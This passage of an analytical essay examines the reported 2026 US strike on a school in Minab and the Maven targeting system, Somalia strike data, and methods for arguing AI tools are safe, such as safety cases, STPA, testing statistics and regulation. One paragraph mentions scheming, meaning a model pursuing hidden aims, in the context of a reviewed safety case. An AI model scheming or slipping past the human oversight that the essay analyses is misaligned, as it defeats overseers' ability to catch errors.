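CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. That comparison does not show what share of the targets were correct. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy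 fell below 30%. The models may have improved since, and recognising a lorry is a different task from noticing that a barracks has become a school.

### The strike and the number of dead

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during lessons, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. The Associated Press report *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

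Counts of the dead differ. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. Later counts are lower. Crust News reports the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. A UN fact-finding mission also found at least 156 deaths, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's figure of 123 children. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed,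 but it comes from one side in the war.

### How an old record reached the target list

The Pentagon has not published its review of the strike. Most of what is known about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for an investigation published in September 2026. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation at length, in a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) is more neutral and agrees on the main points.

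| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| Before the wall | The building stands inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard | A military site |
| 2013–2016 | A wall separates the building from the naval base | Still a military site |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Still a military site |
| 2019 | The changes remain visible | An analyst notes them in a tool with no link to the main target database |
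| 28 February 2026 | Children are in class | Officers have produced coordinates from the old record |

Public satellite images show the changes at the site. Livingstone and Political Bytes (2026) report that Amnesty International and the American broadcaster NPR both used such images to date the wall.

The account of the records depends on unnamed officials, but several news organisations have reported parts of it. According to Futurism, the New York Times reported in March that Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post's own sources said that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause (Washington Post, 2026). The Decoder attributes the story of the analyst's 2019 note to the Los Angeles Times.

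Many of the errors described earlier spread because parts of a system had more connections than anyone realised. In Minab, the harm came from a missing connection. The wrong record could reach the people planning strikes, but the correction was in a separate tool. A targeting system needs to get corrections to everyone who might receive the original error. Schwartz, in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, cites the Times as saying that investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command, or why nobody had verified it.

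### Fewer people and less time

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have caught the mistake. These teams helped commanders plan targets and kept "no strike" lists that included schools, according to Political Bytes. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and that two current officials confirmed the number. The Pentagon's watchdog criticised the cuts and found that the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures against civilian harm, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026).

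The cuts are well documented, but their effect on this strike is less certain. Officials told Bloomberg that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Even the full team would have struggled to check every target at the last moment, because 1,000 targets at the 30 minutes per check assumed earlier would take ten people 50 hours each. But the wall had stood for about a decade, so a larger team could have found the error long before the war.

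The pace of the campaign is public, but accounts of how targets were checked come from unnamed officials. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long people spent on each target, because many worked at once and had prepared some targets years earlier. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a report that planners added hundreds of sites to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. It is unclear whether the school was one of them. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes rather than hours.

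Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. If this is accurate, they had a wrong mental model of the tool and treated the absence of a warning as evidence that someone or something had checked the intelligence. FirstEnergy's operators similarly assumed that the grid was working normally because their alarm system was silent.

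A reviewer who looked at the site might still have missed the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. Military experts told Semafor they did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

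### What remains unknown about the part AI played

Nobody outside the investigation can say whether Maven proposed the school as a target, raised its priority, or only displayed a record that people had already chosen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports senior officials as saying that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, but this describes the campaign as a whole. The Decoder says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets. Both could be true if the school was on a list before any language model processed it.

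It is also unclear whether the screen showed the age of the record, how long anyone looked at the record, and whether that person could easily have opened a recent image. The software's logs might settle some of these points. Without those logs, the phrase "overreliance on AI", which officials used when describing the review, could mean either that people accepted a bad recommendation or that they skipped a check because they thought the software had done it.

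The review may contain the answers. According to an official cited by Egypt Independent, Central Command received investigators' findings in April and then wanted to look further into failures that went back years. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had never ordered the standard intelligence review, according to Crust News. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold the nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported the same. No word of the report's release had emerged by early December.

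### Tool, data, staffing or command

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's sources also blamed people rather than AI, and the officials in the Times report called the bombing "human error" whatever the investigation found about AI. So far no report describes a malfunction in Maven, but it could still have been badly designed. If Maven showed a ten-year-old description in the same way as a day-old one, its designers left out information the operator needed.

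The faulty record is the best-supported cause of the strike. A correct entry would almost certainly have kept the school off the target list, and the old entry could have led to the same strike even if people had planned the whole campaign by hand. However, any large database contains errors, and this entry had been wrong for about ten years. The faulty record alone does not explain why the military had no reliable way to find the mistake before firing.

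Explanations that stress staffing and tempo answer that question by tracing the strike to leaders, who decided how many reviewers to keep and how many targets to hit on the first day. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Crust News adds that the mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and considered the failure to update the database worse than negligence. The State Department said the UN report was not credible.

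YAC News reports that the mission concluded the missile was aimed at the school. This rules out a stray missile, but it doesn't show that the people who chose the coordinates knew a school was there. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court would require.

These explanations are compatible. The error began with the old record, and the cuts, the pace and perhaps the design of the display made it less likely that anyone would stop it. The evidence that AI picked out a school by itself is much weaker.

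### More AI as the remedy

According to Erfan, Palantir added functions to Maven after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The Pentagon has not announced comparable changes to its own procedures. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In a letter, Senator Schiff's office (2026) also asked for a plan of specific corrective actions. The Civilian Protection Center still had nine people that month, and officials told The Intercept that its staff could not investigate the Minab strike.

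The case for automatic checking is strong when people cannot check everything. Software can compare dated images of every site on a list, and the changes in Minab had been visible from space since at least 2018. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that a checking tool flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the others. (These rates are invented.)

| | 1,000 targets | 5,000 targets |
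|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets on the list | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong targets that the tool flags | 16 | 80 |
| Correct targets that the tool flags | 49 | 245 |
| Human checking time, at 30 minutes per flag | 32.5 hours | 162.5 hours |
| Wrong targets that get through | 4 | 20 |

For 1,000 targets, the tool reduces the human work from 500 hours to 32.5, and only four wrong targets get through if people judge every flagged case correctly. But if commanders use the time saved to strike five times as many targets, 20 wrong ones get through, the same number as in the original 1,000 with no checking.

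The result also depends on which sources the tool compares. A checker that read only the main database would have missed the error about Minab, because the entry was wrong but internally consistent. To catch it, the checker would have needed recent images or the analyst's separate note. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to catch old intelligence before the strike may also rely on it more now that Palantir has announced a function for this. The Pentagon could test the function on old records with known errors, including some that are hard to see in images. Automatic checking seems a useful addition to human review, but a poor reason to employ fewer reviewers.

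### Whether human approval is enough

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their view. Officers prepared the coordinates, and no report suggests that Maven fired the missiles by itself, so a requirement for human approval would not have prevented the strike.

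Human approval is still useful because reviewers can reject a target, but only if they have the time and independent information to tell whether it is wrong.

International negotiations may not fill this gap. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference were deciding whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) repeats The Intercept's point that the UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target. Maven would fall outside it because people order the strikes.

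### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven was in use long before the war with Iran. The first case in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, is a 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected the claim of civilian harm. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people made the fatal mistake of misjudging who was inside.

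The study also compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived there. Airwars records reports of each strike and counts the minimum number of civilians killed. Bot Mutiny gives the totals, which can be used to calculate the deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
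| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of harmful strikes rose from about 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

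Maven may have helped raise the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets and act on them faster. But other changes happened at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The military no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and lower-ranking officers could approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes or the harm from each one, even without Maven.

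Shabibi also finds no evidence for supporters' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair criticism, but it does not prove that Maven made things worse, because the looser rules might have led to even more deaths without it. The first models were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited by The Intercept. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, where the military recorded the drone footage used to train the first models.

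To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes under the same rules that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven and may not always know. When Airwars asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a man named Abdul-Rahman, Central Command first replied that there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, then said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's own assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target.

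## Showing that a complex tool is safe enough

An investigation can explain a strike like the one on Minab only after people have died. Some industries therefore require a *safety case*, an argument made in advance that a system is safe enough. Bloomfield cites British nuclear regulation, where a safety case must also show that the people in charge understand the risks they accept.

*Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety Assurance* (Sheard, Konrad and colleagues, 2017) describes a safety case as a hierarchy in which the top claim depends on sub-claims, which divide further until evidence can show directly that each one is true. The top claim allows for some risk. For American military AI, Kapusta and colleagues propose the claim that a system will work "without introducing unacceptable risks", and only "while operating within its defined scope".

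### A safety case for a dosing tool

Suppose an intensive care unit wants a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis, such as fluids through a drip and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The unit could claim, "When our doctors use version 2 of the tool for adults with sepsis, it adds no unacceptable risk." The claim specifies the version, the users and the patients because evidence about one combination may not hold for another.

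| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | How complexity weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| We have listed the dangerous recommendations | Expert judgement, past accidents, a hazard analysis | Some dangers come from combinations that nobody considered |
| The tool rarely makes one | Tests on past patients | Tests cover few of the possible cases, and an update changes the tool |
| The tool receives correct and recent data | Sensor checks, a time stamp on every input | A hidden link can bring in an old or wrong value |
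| Doctors stop the dangerous recommendations that remain | Simulations, records of rejected advice | Doctors may see the same wrong data, lack time or trust the tool too much |
| The unit can cope without the tool | Drills with the tool switched off | Skills fade, and managers may cut staff |

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) produced evidence for the first two sub-claims. Their tool, the AI Clinician, had learned from hospital records which doses tended to precede survival. With expert advice, they defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure. Across 984,269 decision points from past patients, doctors had made one of these decisions 21,489 times, and the tool would have recommended one 20,079 times. After the researchers retrained the tool with a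 penalty for such decisions, that number fell to 18,929.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) would class this as a comparative argument, which infers safety from a comparison with a baseline such as human performance. The comparison is weaker than it looks. The counts come from the data that trained the tool, so they may make it look safer than it is. Some of the doctors' decisions may also have been reasonable, since the patients whose low blood pressure they left untreated tended to be less ill otherwise. The retrained tool still made a dangerous recommendation about once in every 52 decisions. Festor and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that is not ready for hospital use.

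Even if all five sub-claims are true, the top claim could be false, because safety depends on how the parts interact. Ale and Slater (2023), in *Complexity for complexity*, object that most methods of arguing for safety divide a system into components and try to make each more reliable. Kapusta and colleagues give an example in which a safety board approves a robot's mechanical parts and a security team checks its software for familiar weaknesses, but neither asks whether an attacker could feed the robot false sensor data and make it move dangerously. A safety case therefore needs at least one sub-claim about how the parts interact.

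Bloomfield warns that a safety case can also fail by becoming an exercise in producing documents. Software that writes fluent safety arguments makes this more likely. Bloomfield proposes a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which each person involved in the decision sets out what they understand so that others can challenge it. For instance, a manager who approved the dosing tool would have to explain why they expect doctors to notice a wrong dose. The proposal is new, and Bloomfield suggests ways to evaluate it but reports no results.

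### The claim that doctors will catch errors

Much of the safety argument depends on the fourth sub-claim, because it has to cover whatever the first three miss. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested it with 38 doctors in a simulated ward. The doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses, or 92% including those for which they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of safe doses.

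If 190 of every 10,000 recommendations were dangerous, roughly the retrained AI Clinician's rate, and doctors stopped 83% of them, about 32 would get through. The real number could be higher because the doctors in the simulation had no time pressure, the errors were extreme, and two of every six recommendations were unsafe, which gave doctors more reason for suspicion than a 2% rate would. They also paid no extra attention to the patient's chart or monitor after seeing an unsafe recommendation, so they might miss an error that only a second look at the data would reveal.

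*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader adds safety only if the two readers fail on different cases. Readers that fail on the same cases pose the same problem as the two alerts from one source discussed earlier. If a tool and a doctor each miss 10% of diagnoses and their errors are independent, 1% of diagnoses get past both. If the doctor misses half of the cases that the tool misses, 5% get past both.

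Rejecting wrong advice also doesn't always lead to the right action. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examines AI systems that work through a clinical case in steps. In a set of hospital cases, rejection alone led to a repair of the wrong step by the next checkpoint 26% of the time, barely more than the 24% with no intervention. A structured correction raised this to 74%, but a new and potentially harmful problem followed in 28% of cases, compared with 19% after rejection alone.

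In a safety case, "a human will review the output" is too vague to serve as a sub-claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers raised this problem with Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning pursuing hidden aims of its own. The argument relied on human oversight without specifying what the overseers would do, even though AI output may exceed what people can realistically review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a fuller description of oversight for a tool that reads head scans. It states the purpose of the oversight, the errors to look for and the intended outcomes, and lists risks such as confusion about when to step in.

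A testable claim about the dosing tool might be that a doctor who has at least five minutes and a blood-pressure reading from a separate sensor stops at least 80% of dangerous doses. The unit could check this in a simulation with realistic workloads, in which most of the tool's advice is correct.

### Counting the ways an error can spread

A safety case can also become too long for anyone to check. Sheard and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for the point at which aircraft electronics become too complex for the FAA to assure. They measured the complexity of the safety argument instead of the length of the software. Each way that an error can pass from one component to another needs its own piece of argument, so they count those ways:

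error-propagation complexity = the sum, over all modes, components and propagation points, of (outgoing failures × components they can reach)

A *mode* is a phase of operation, such as take-off or landing, and a *propagation point* is any output through which a failure can leave a component. Suppose a hospital tool has a normal mode and a backup mode, and a sensor feed, a model and a display server are active in both. Each of these components has one output, which can pass on a wrong value or a missing value, and either failure can reach two other components.

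2 modes × 3 components × 1 point × 2 failures × 2 components reached = 24

Suppose other departments connect their own programs, so that each output reaches five components instead of two. The total rises to 60, even if the new programs pass nothing on and the original three components stay the same. A developer who looked only at the tool's own code would see no difference.

To find a limit, Sheard and colleagues started from the Boeing 787, on which the FAA had spent 200,000 staff-hours. They assumed that half of this time, or 50 staff-years, went on electronics. They estimated that reviewers need between 2.4 and 7.8 staff-years for every 1,000 possible propagations. In 50 staff-years, reviewers could handle about 6,400 propagations at the slow rate and 21,000 at the fast one. They tentatively call a system with fewer than 6,400 possible propagations assurable, one with more than 21,000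 too complex, and anything in between borderline.

Sheard and colleagues call many of these numbers speculative and want readers to treat the boundary "very cautiously". That caution is justified because the fast rate comes from one researcher who timed two readings of each of two small safety cases, and the slow rate comes from experience of inspecting code. The calculation also assumes that reviewers check each propagation against 30 hazards in two modes, and both limits would double if there were only 15 hazards.

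The measure also did poorly in one of its own tests. An engine control system scored 17 and an elegant redesign of it scored 16, although the original took two to three times as much effort to review.

The formula is also limited for learned models, because it treats each component as a closed box and leaves its inside to other checks, such as exhaustive testing of small units of aircraft software. No one can test a learned model that way, yet the formula could give a large neural network with one output no more weight than a thermometer. *Measuring Complexity for System Safety Assurance* (Sheard, 2017), a set of slides on the project, lists emergent behaviour, concurrency and cybersecurity as topics for future research. A fault in concurrency, which means processes running at the same time, silenced FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003.

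The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two designs of one tool than for declaring either safe. The idea behind it applies more widely, because whether a tool is too complex depends on who is available to review it. At the estimated rates, one reviewer could handle 130 to 420 propagations a year. A hospital may have less than one full-time reviewer for all its software.

### What a test without failures shows

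Testing can directly support a safety case, but ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a tool fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it succeeds in all of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

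| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed without a failure | Time at 20 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 411 years |

A tool also has to be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would average three failures in 30,000 cases, and would pass without a failure only 5% of the time. A tool ten times as reliable would pass 74% of the time. After a single failure, the testers would need about 47,000 cases in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

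The rule assumes that the test cases resemble those the tool will meet. If 1% of the 30,000 patients are on dialysis, the test includes only 300 dialysis patients, so it shows a failure rate below 1 in 100 for them, not 1 in 10,000. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure. Festor and colleagues tested only for clearly dangerous doses because, they point out, experts don't agree on the best way to treat sepsis.

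Tests that involve people are even smaller. Even if the doctors in the simulated ward had stopped all 76 unsafe doses, the result would have shown only that such doctors miss fewer than about 4% of unsafe doses.

A long record of use has the same limit. GE's customers had run the alarm software behind the 2003 blackout for three million hours without triggering its fault. By the 3/n rule, that record was consistent with one failure per million hours. A hundred power companies together would run such software for 876,000 hours a year, so nearly one failure a year among them was still possible.

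### What an update does to the evidence

Strictly speaking, an update resets n to zero, because the earlier tests were of different software. A supplier can recover some of the evidence quickly by running the new version on the stored cases. This works if the cases still resemble current patients and the developers haven't used them to adjust the model. If the new version's answers differ from the old version's in only 150 of 30,000 cases, experts can examine those 150 closely.

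Stored cases can't show how people will respond to the new advice. A more accurate version can still lead to more mistakes on the ward, as the earlier dialysis example showed. The unit would have to repeat some of its simulations with staff, and the 150 changed cases would be good material.

Frequent updates make it harder to show that a tool is safe enough. If a tool handles 20 cases a day and changes every month, its current version never has a record of more than about 600 live cases. Even if that record is perfect, it shows only that the failure rate is below 1 in 200. Kapusta and colleagues want developers to retest AI systems periodically and after important events, and want approval to depend on this retesting. That is sensible, but it means the safety case is never finished and someone has to fund its upkeep.

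### Looking for unsafe actions with STPA

Analysts use hazard analysis to look for dangers before any test reveals them. Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also covers accidents that don't begin with a broken part. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes its four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, diagram which people or components control which others, identify *unsafe control actions*, and work out what could cause each one.

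For the dosing tool, the loss is a patient's death or serious injury. The diagram would show readings going from the patient to the tool and the doctor, advice from the tool to the doctor, and drugs from the doctor to the patient. One control action is giving a vasopressor. Analysts using STPA consider four ways this action could be unsafe.

| Unsafe control action | Example | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
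| The doctor doesn't give the drug | Blood pressure stays dangerously low | A reading is missing, so the tool shows no advice, and the doctor takes this to mean that all is well |
| The doctor gives it and causes a hazard | Blood pressure was already high | The tool used a cuff that reads too low |
| The doctor gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Treatment starts hours late | The tool waits for a laboratory result before making a recommendation |
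| The doctor continues too long or stops too soon | A high dose continues after the patient has recovered | Nobody designed the tool to suggest a reduction |

The last row shows what the method can add. Festor and colleagues suspect that some very sick patients in the records stayed on high doses by mistake, but each of their four dangerous decisions concerns one dose at one moment, so none directly covers how long a treatment lasts. The analysis also produces requirements that engineers can test, such as showing the age of the blood-pressure reading and withholding a recommended dose when the reading is more than 15 minutes old.

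STPA can find accidents in which every part works as specified. At the English chemical plant described earlier, the question about order would have led analysts to consider what happens if the catalyst valve opens before the water valve. The method also covers people and organisations, and it doesn't need failure rates, which developers of a new tool rarely have. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it to a robot that assists with breast scans, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to the most advanced AI systems.

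STPA's lack of probabilities is also its main weakness. A list of unsafe actions doesn't show which are likely, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable or which of two remedies to pay for. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* notes that analysts identify unsafe actions before considering their causes or whether protections already exist. The list can therefore be long. Twenty control actions produce 80 questions before anyone considers different circumstances. The result also depends on the diagram's accuracy. An analyst who assumed that every correction reached the Pentagon's main target database would not have found the missing link behind the Minab strike.

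Language models can do some of the work, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework* proposes. Siddique's warning about AI-written hazard lists applies here, because engineers who check a list may stop looking for hazards it omits.

### When the risk model is too complex

Ale and Slater object more broadly to sophisticated safety analysis because a model becomes harder to understand the more closely it resembles the real system. Engineers once relied mainly on fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Because these trees fit complex systems badly, researchers developed models that include feedback, changing conditions and human behaviour. Such a model can become so hard to understand that its users need a simpler one to make sense of it.

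Another drawback is that an accurate model of a safe system hardly ever produces an accident. Analysts can run it faster than real time and wait for rare accidents, as Ale and Slater acknowledge, but they may be unable to trace the cause of one when it occurs. The models also need data that few organisations collect. To judge whether a shortcut is dangerous, an analyst has to know how often people took it safely as well as how often it preceded an accident.

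Ale and Slater make their strongest point with a list of disasters, including the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London and the 737 MAX crashes, in which they say leaders knew that someone had broken a basic engineering principle. A better model would not have helped leaders who ignored what they already knew. However, all their examples are accidents, and they don't count how often managers ignored similar warnings and nothing happened, so their argument has the same lack of data that they criticise in others.

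*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a Dutch case in which the decision tool was too complex. The tax office used a self-learning program to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the program selected its own warning signs from a large set of personal data. It associated fraud with single parents of colour on low incomes. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. A consultant had advised the office to monitor the program continuously, but the office didn't.

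Ale and Slater think a simple statistical analysis with variables chosen by officials would have been better. Officials could then have seen what the tool was using, though they might still have chosen unfair variables. Dobbe looks beyond the software and draws on Leveson's theory that anyone who controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a model of how the process works. The tax office could stop payments but had no adequate model of what a false accusation did to a family. Dobbe argues that with such a model, the office could have set limits in advance, including a proper way for families to contest the decision.

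### Designs that need a shorter argument

An organisation can simplify a safety case by changing the tool instead of analysing it further. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum distinguish the complexity of a problem from the complexity of the program that solves it. Sepsis will remain complicated, but designers can decide how much of the safety argument depends on a learned model.

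For the AI Clinician, a small separate program could block the four dangerous decisions whatever the model recommended. Engineers could read and test all of it. It would need exceptions, because some patients, such as those with brain injuries, may need high blood pressure. It would also work only if its readings were correct. Still, a few readable rules would support the second sub-claim better than a training penalty that left 18,929 dangerous recommendations.

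Decoupling parts reduces the number of paths an error can take. In the earlier calculation, the total would fall from 60 to 24 if each output again reached two components instead of five. The organisation could do this by restricting access to the tool's scores, though other departments might lose useful information.

Independent protection can also reduce the testing needed. In the hydrogen example, an automatic shutdown works without the AI tool or the operators. Suppose the tool and its operators fail to stop one dangerous leak in 100, and the shutdown fails in one in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both fail to stop one leak in 100,000. Testing the whole system to that level would take 300,000 leaks without a failure. Testing the protections separately would take about 300 for the tool and its operators and 3,000 for the shutdown.

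The saving in testing depends on the two protections failing independently, which separate tests don't measure. If both read the same sensor, and it fails in one leak in 2,000, about 51 leaks in 100,000 would get through instead of one. A second data source is therefore valuable, provided it doesn't share a power supply, a database or a maintenance error with the first.

A fallback procedure limits the harm from causes that no one predicted. Dulac and colleagues observe that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every way it could sink. For the dosing tool, the fallback might be the unit's written sepsis guideline and an extra nurse. Staff must know when to use the fallback, so a good one includes a signal that the tool has failed. It also includes regular practice without the tool.

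Added protection can also add complexity, so a separate check is worth having when it is much simpler than the tool it checks. A second neural network that reviews the first would need its own safety case.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the rules for a medical tool depend largely on whether it counts as a medical device. Under the FDA's current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must work with medical information, not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, make recommendations to professionals, and let them independently review the basis for those recommendations. A single blood-glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern.

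Urgency also affects whether the FDA enforces its device rules. The guidance describes a tool that predicts a patient's risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for this tool, but the same tool would remain a regulated device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. According to the National Law Review, the agency will also consider time pressure and the degree of automation when it judges whether a professional can really review the basis for a recommendation.

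The approach still has a gap because the legal test is whether the software is *intended* to let professionals review its reasoning, and a tool can meet it without evidence that they do so or that they catch its errors. For an exempt tool, the law doesn't require proof of the sub-claim that most needs it, so a careful hospital would have to test that sub-claim itself. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

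For tools that do count as devices, the FDA can approve some updates in advance if the manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The plan describes the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application, but other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

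A plan for the dosing tool might allow the supplier to retrain it on recent patients if the new version passed a fixed set of tests, including separate tests for dialysis patients and other small groups. The plan would not cover adding a new kind of input. Such a plan is a reasonable compromise between freezing the model while the patient population changes and letting the supplier alter it freely. It should also require the supplier to tell users which cases the new version handles differently.

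The European Union's AI Act sets requirements according to how a tool is used. Article 14 requires the designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard it or stop the system. The article doesn't set a review time or the share of errors that reviewers should catch. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as decisions on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a tool like Maven.

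In European aviation guidance, the evidence expected of developers depends on how much the AI does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes between AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person as a team, and more autonomous systems. It asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to justify the data and training process as well as the finished model. This approach suits learned software because its behaviour comes largely from its data.

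The three approaches differ most in how they treat updates. The AI Act and the FDA both accept changes that the developer specified in advance and the original assessment covered. Under the FDA's approach, an American hospital's tool could be retrained every month if each version passed the agreed tests. The aviation agency's guidance for machine learning has so far dealt with models that stay fixed after approval, so it would not cover a flight-planning tool that kept learning in service.

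## Who gets blamed when causes cannot be separated

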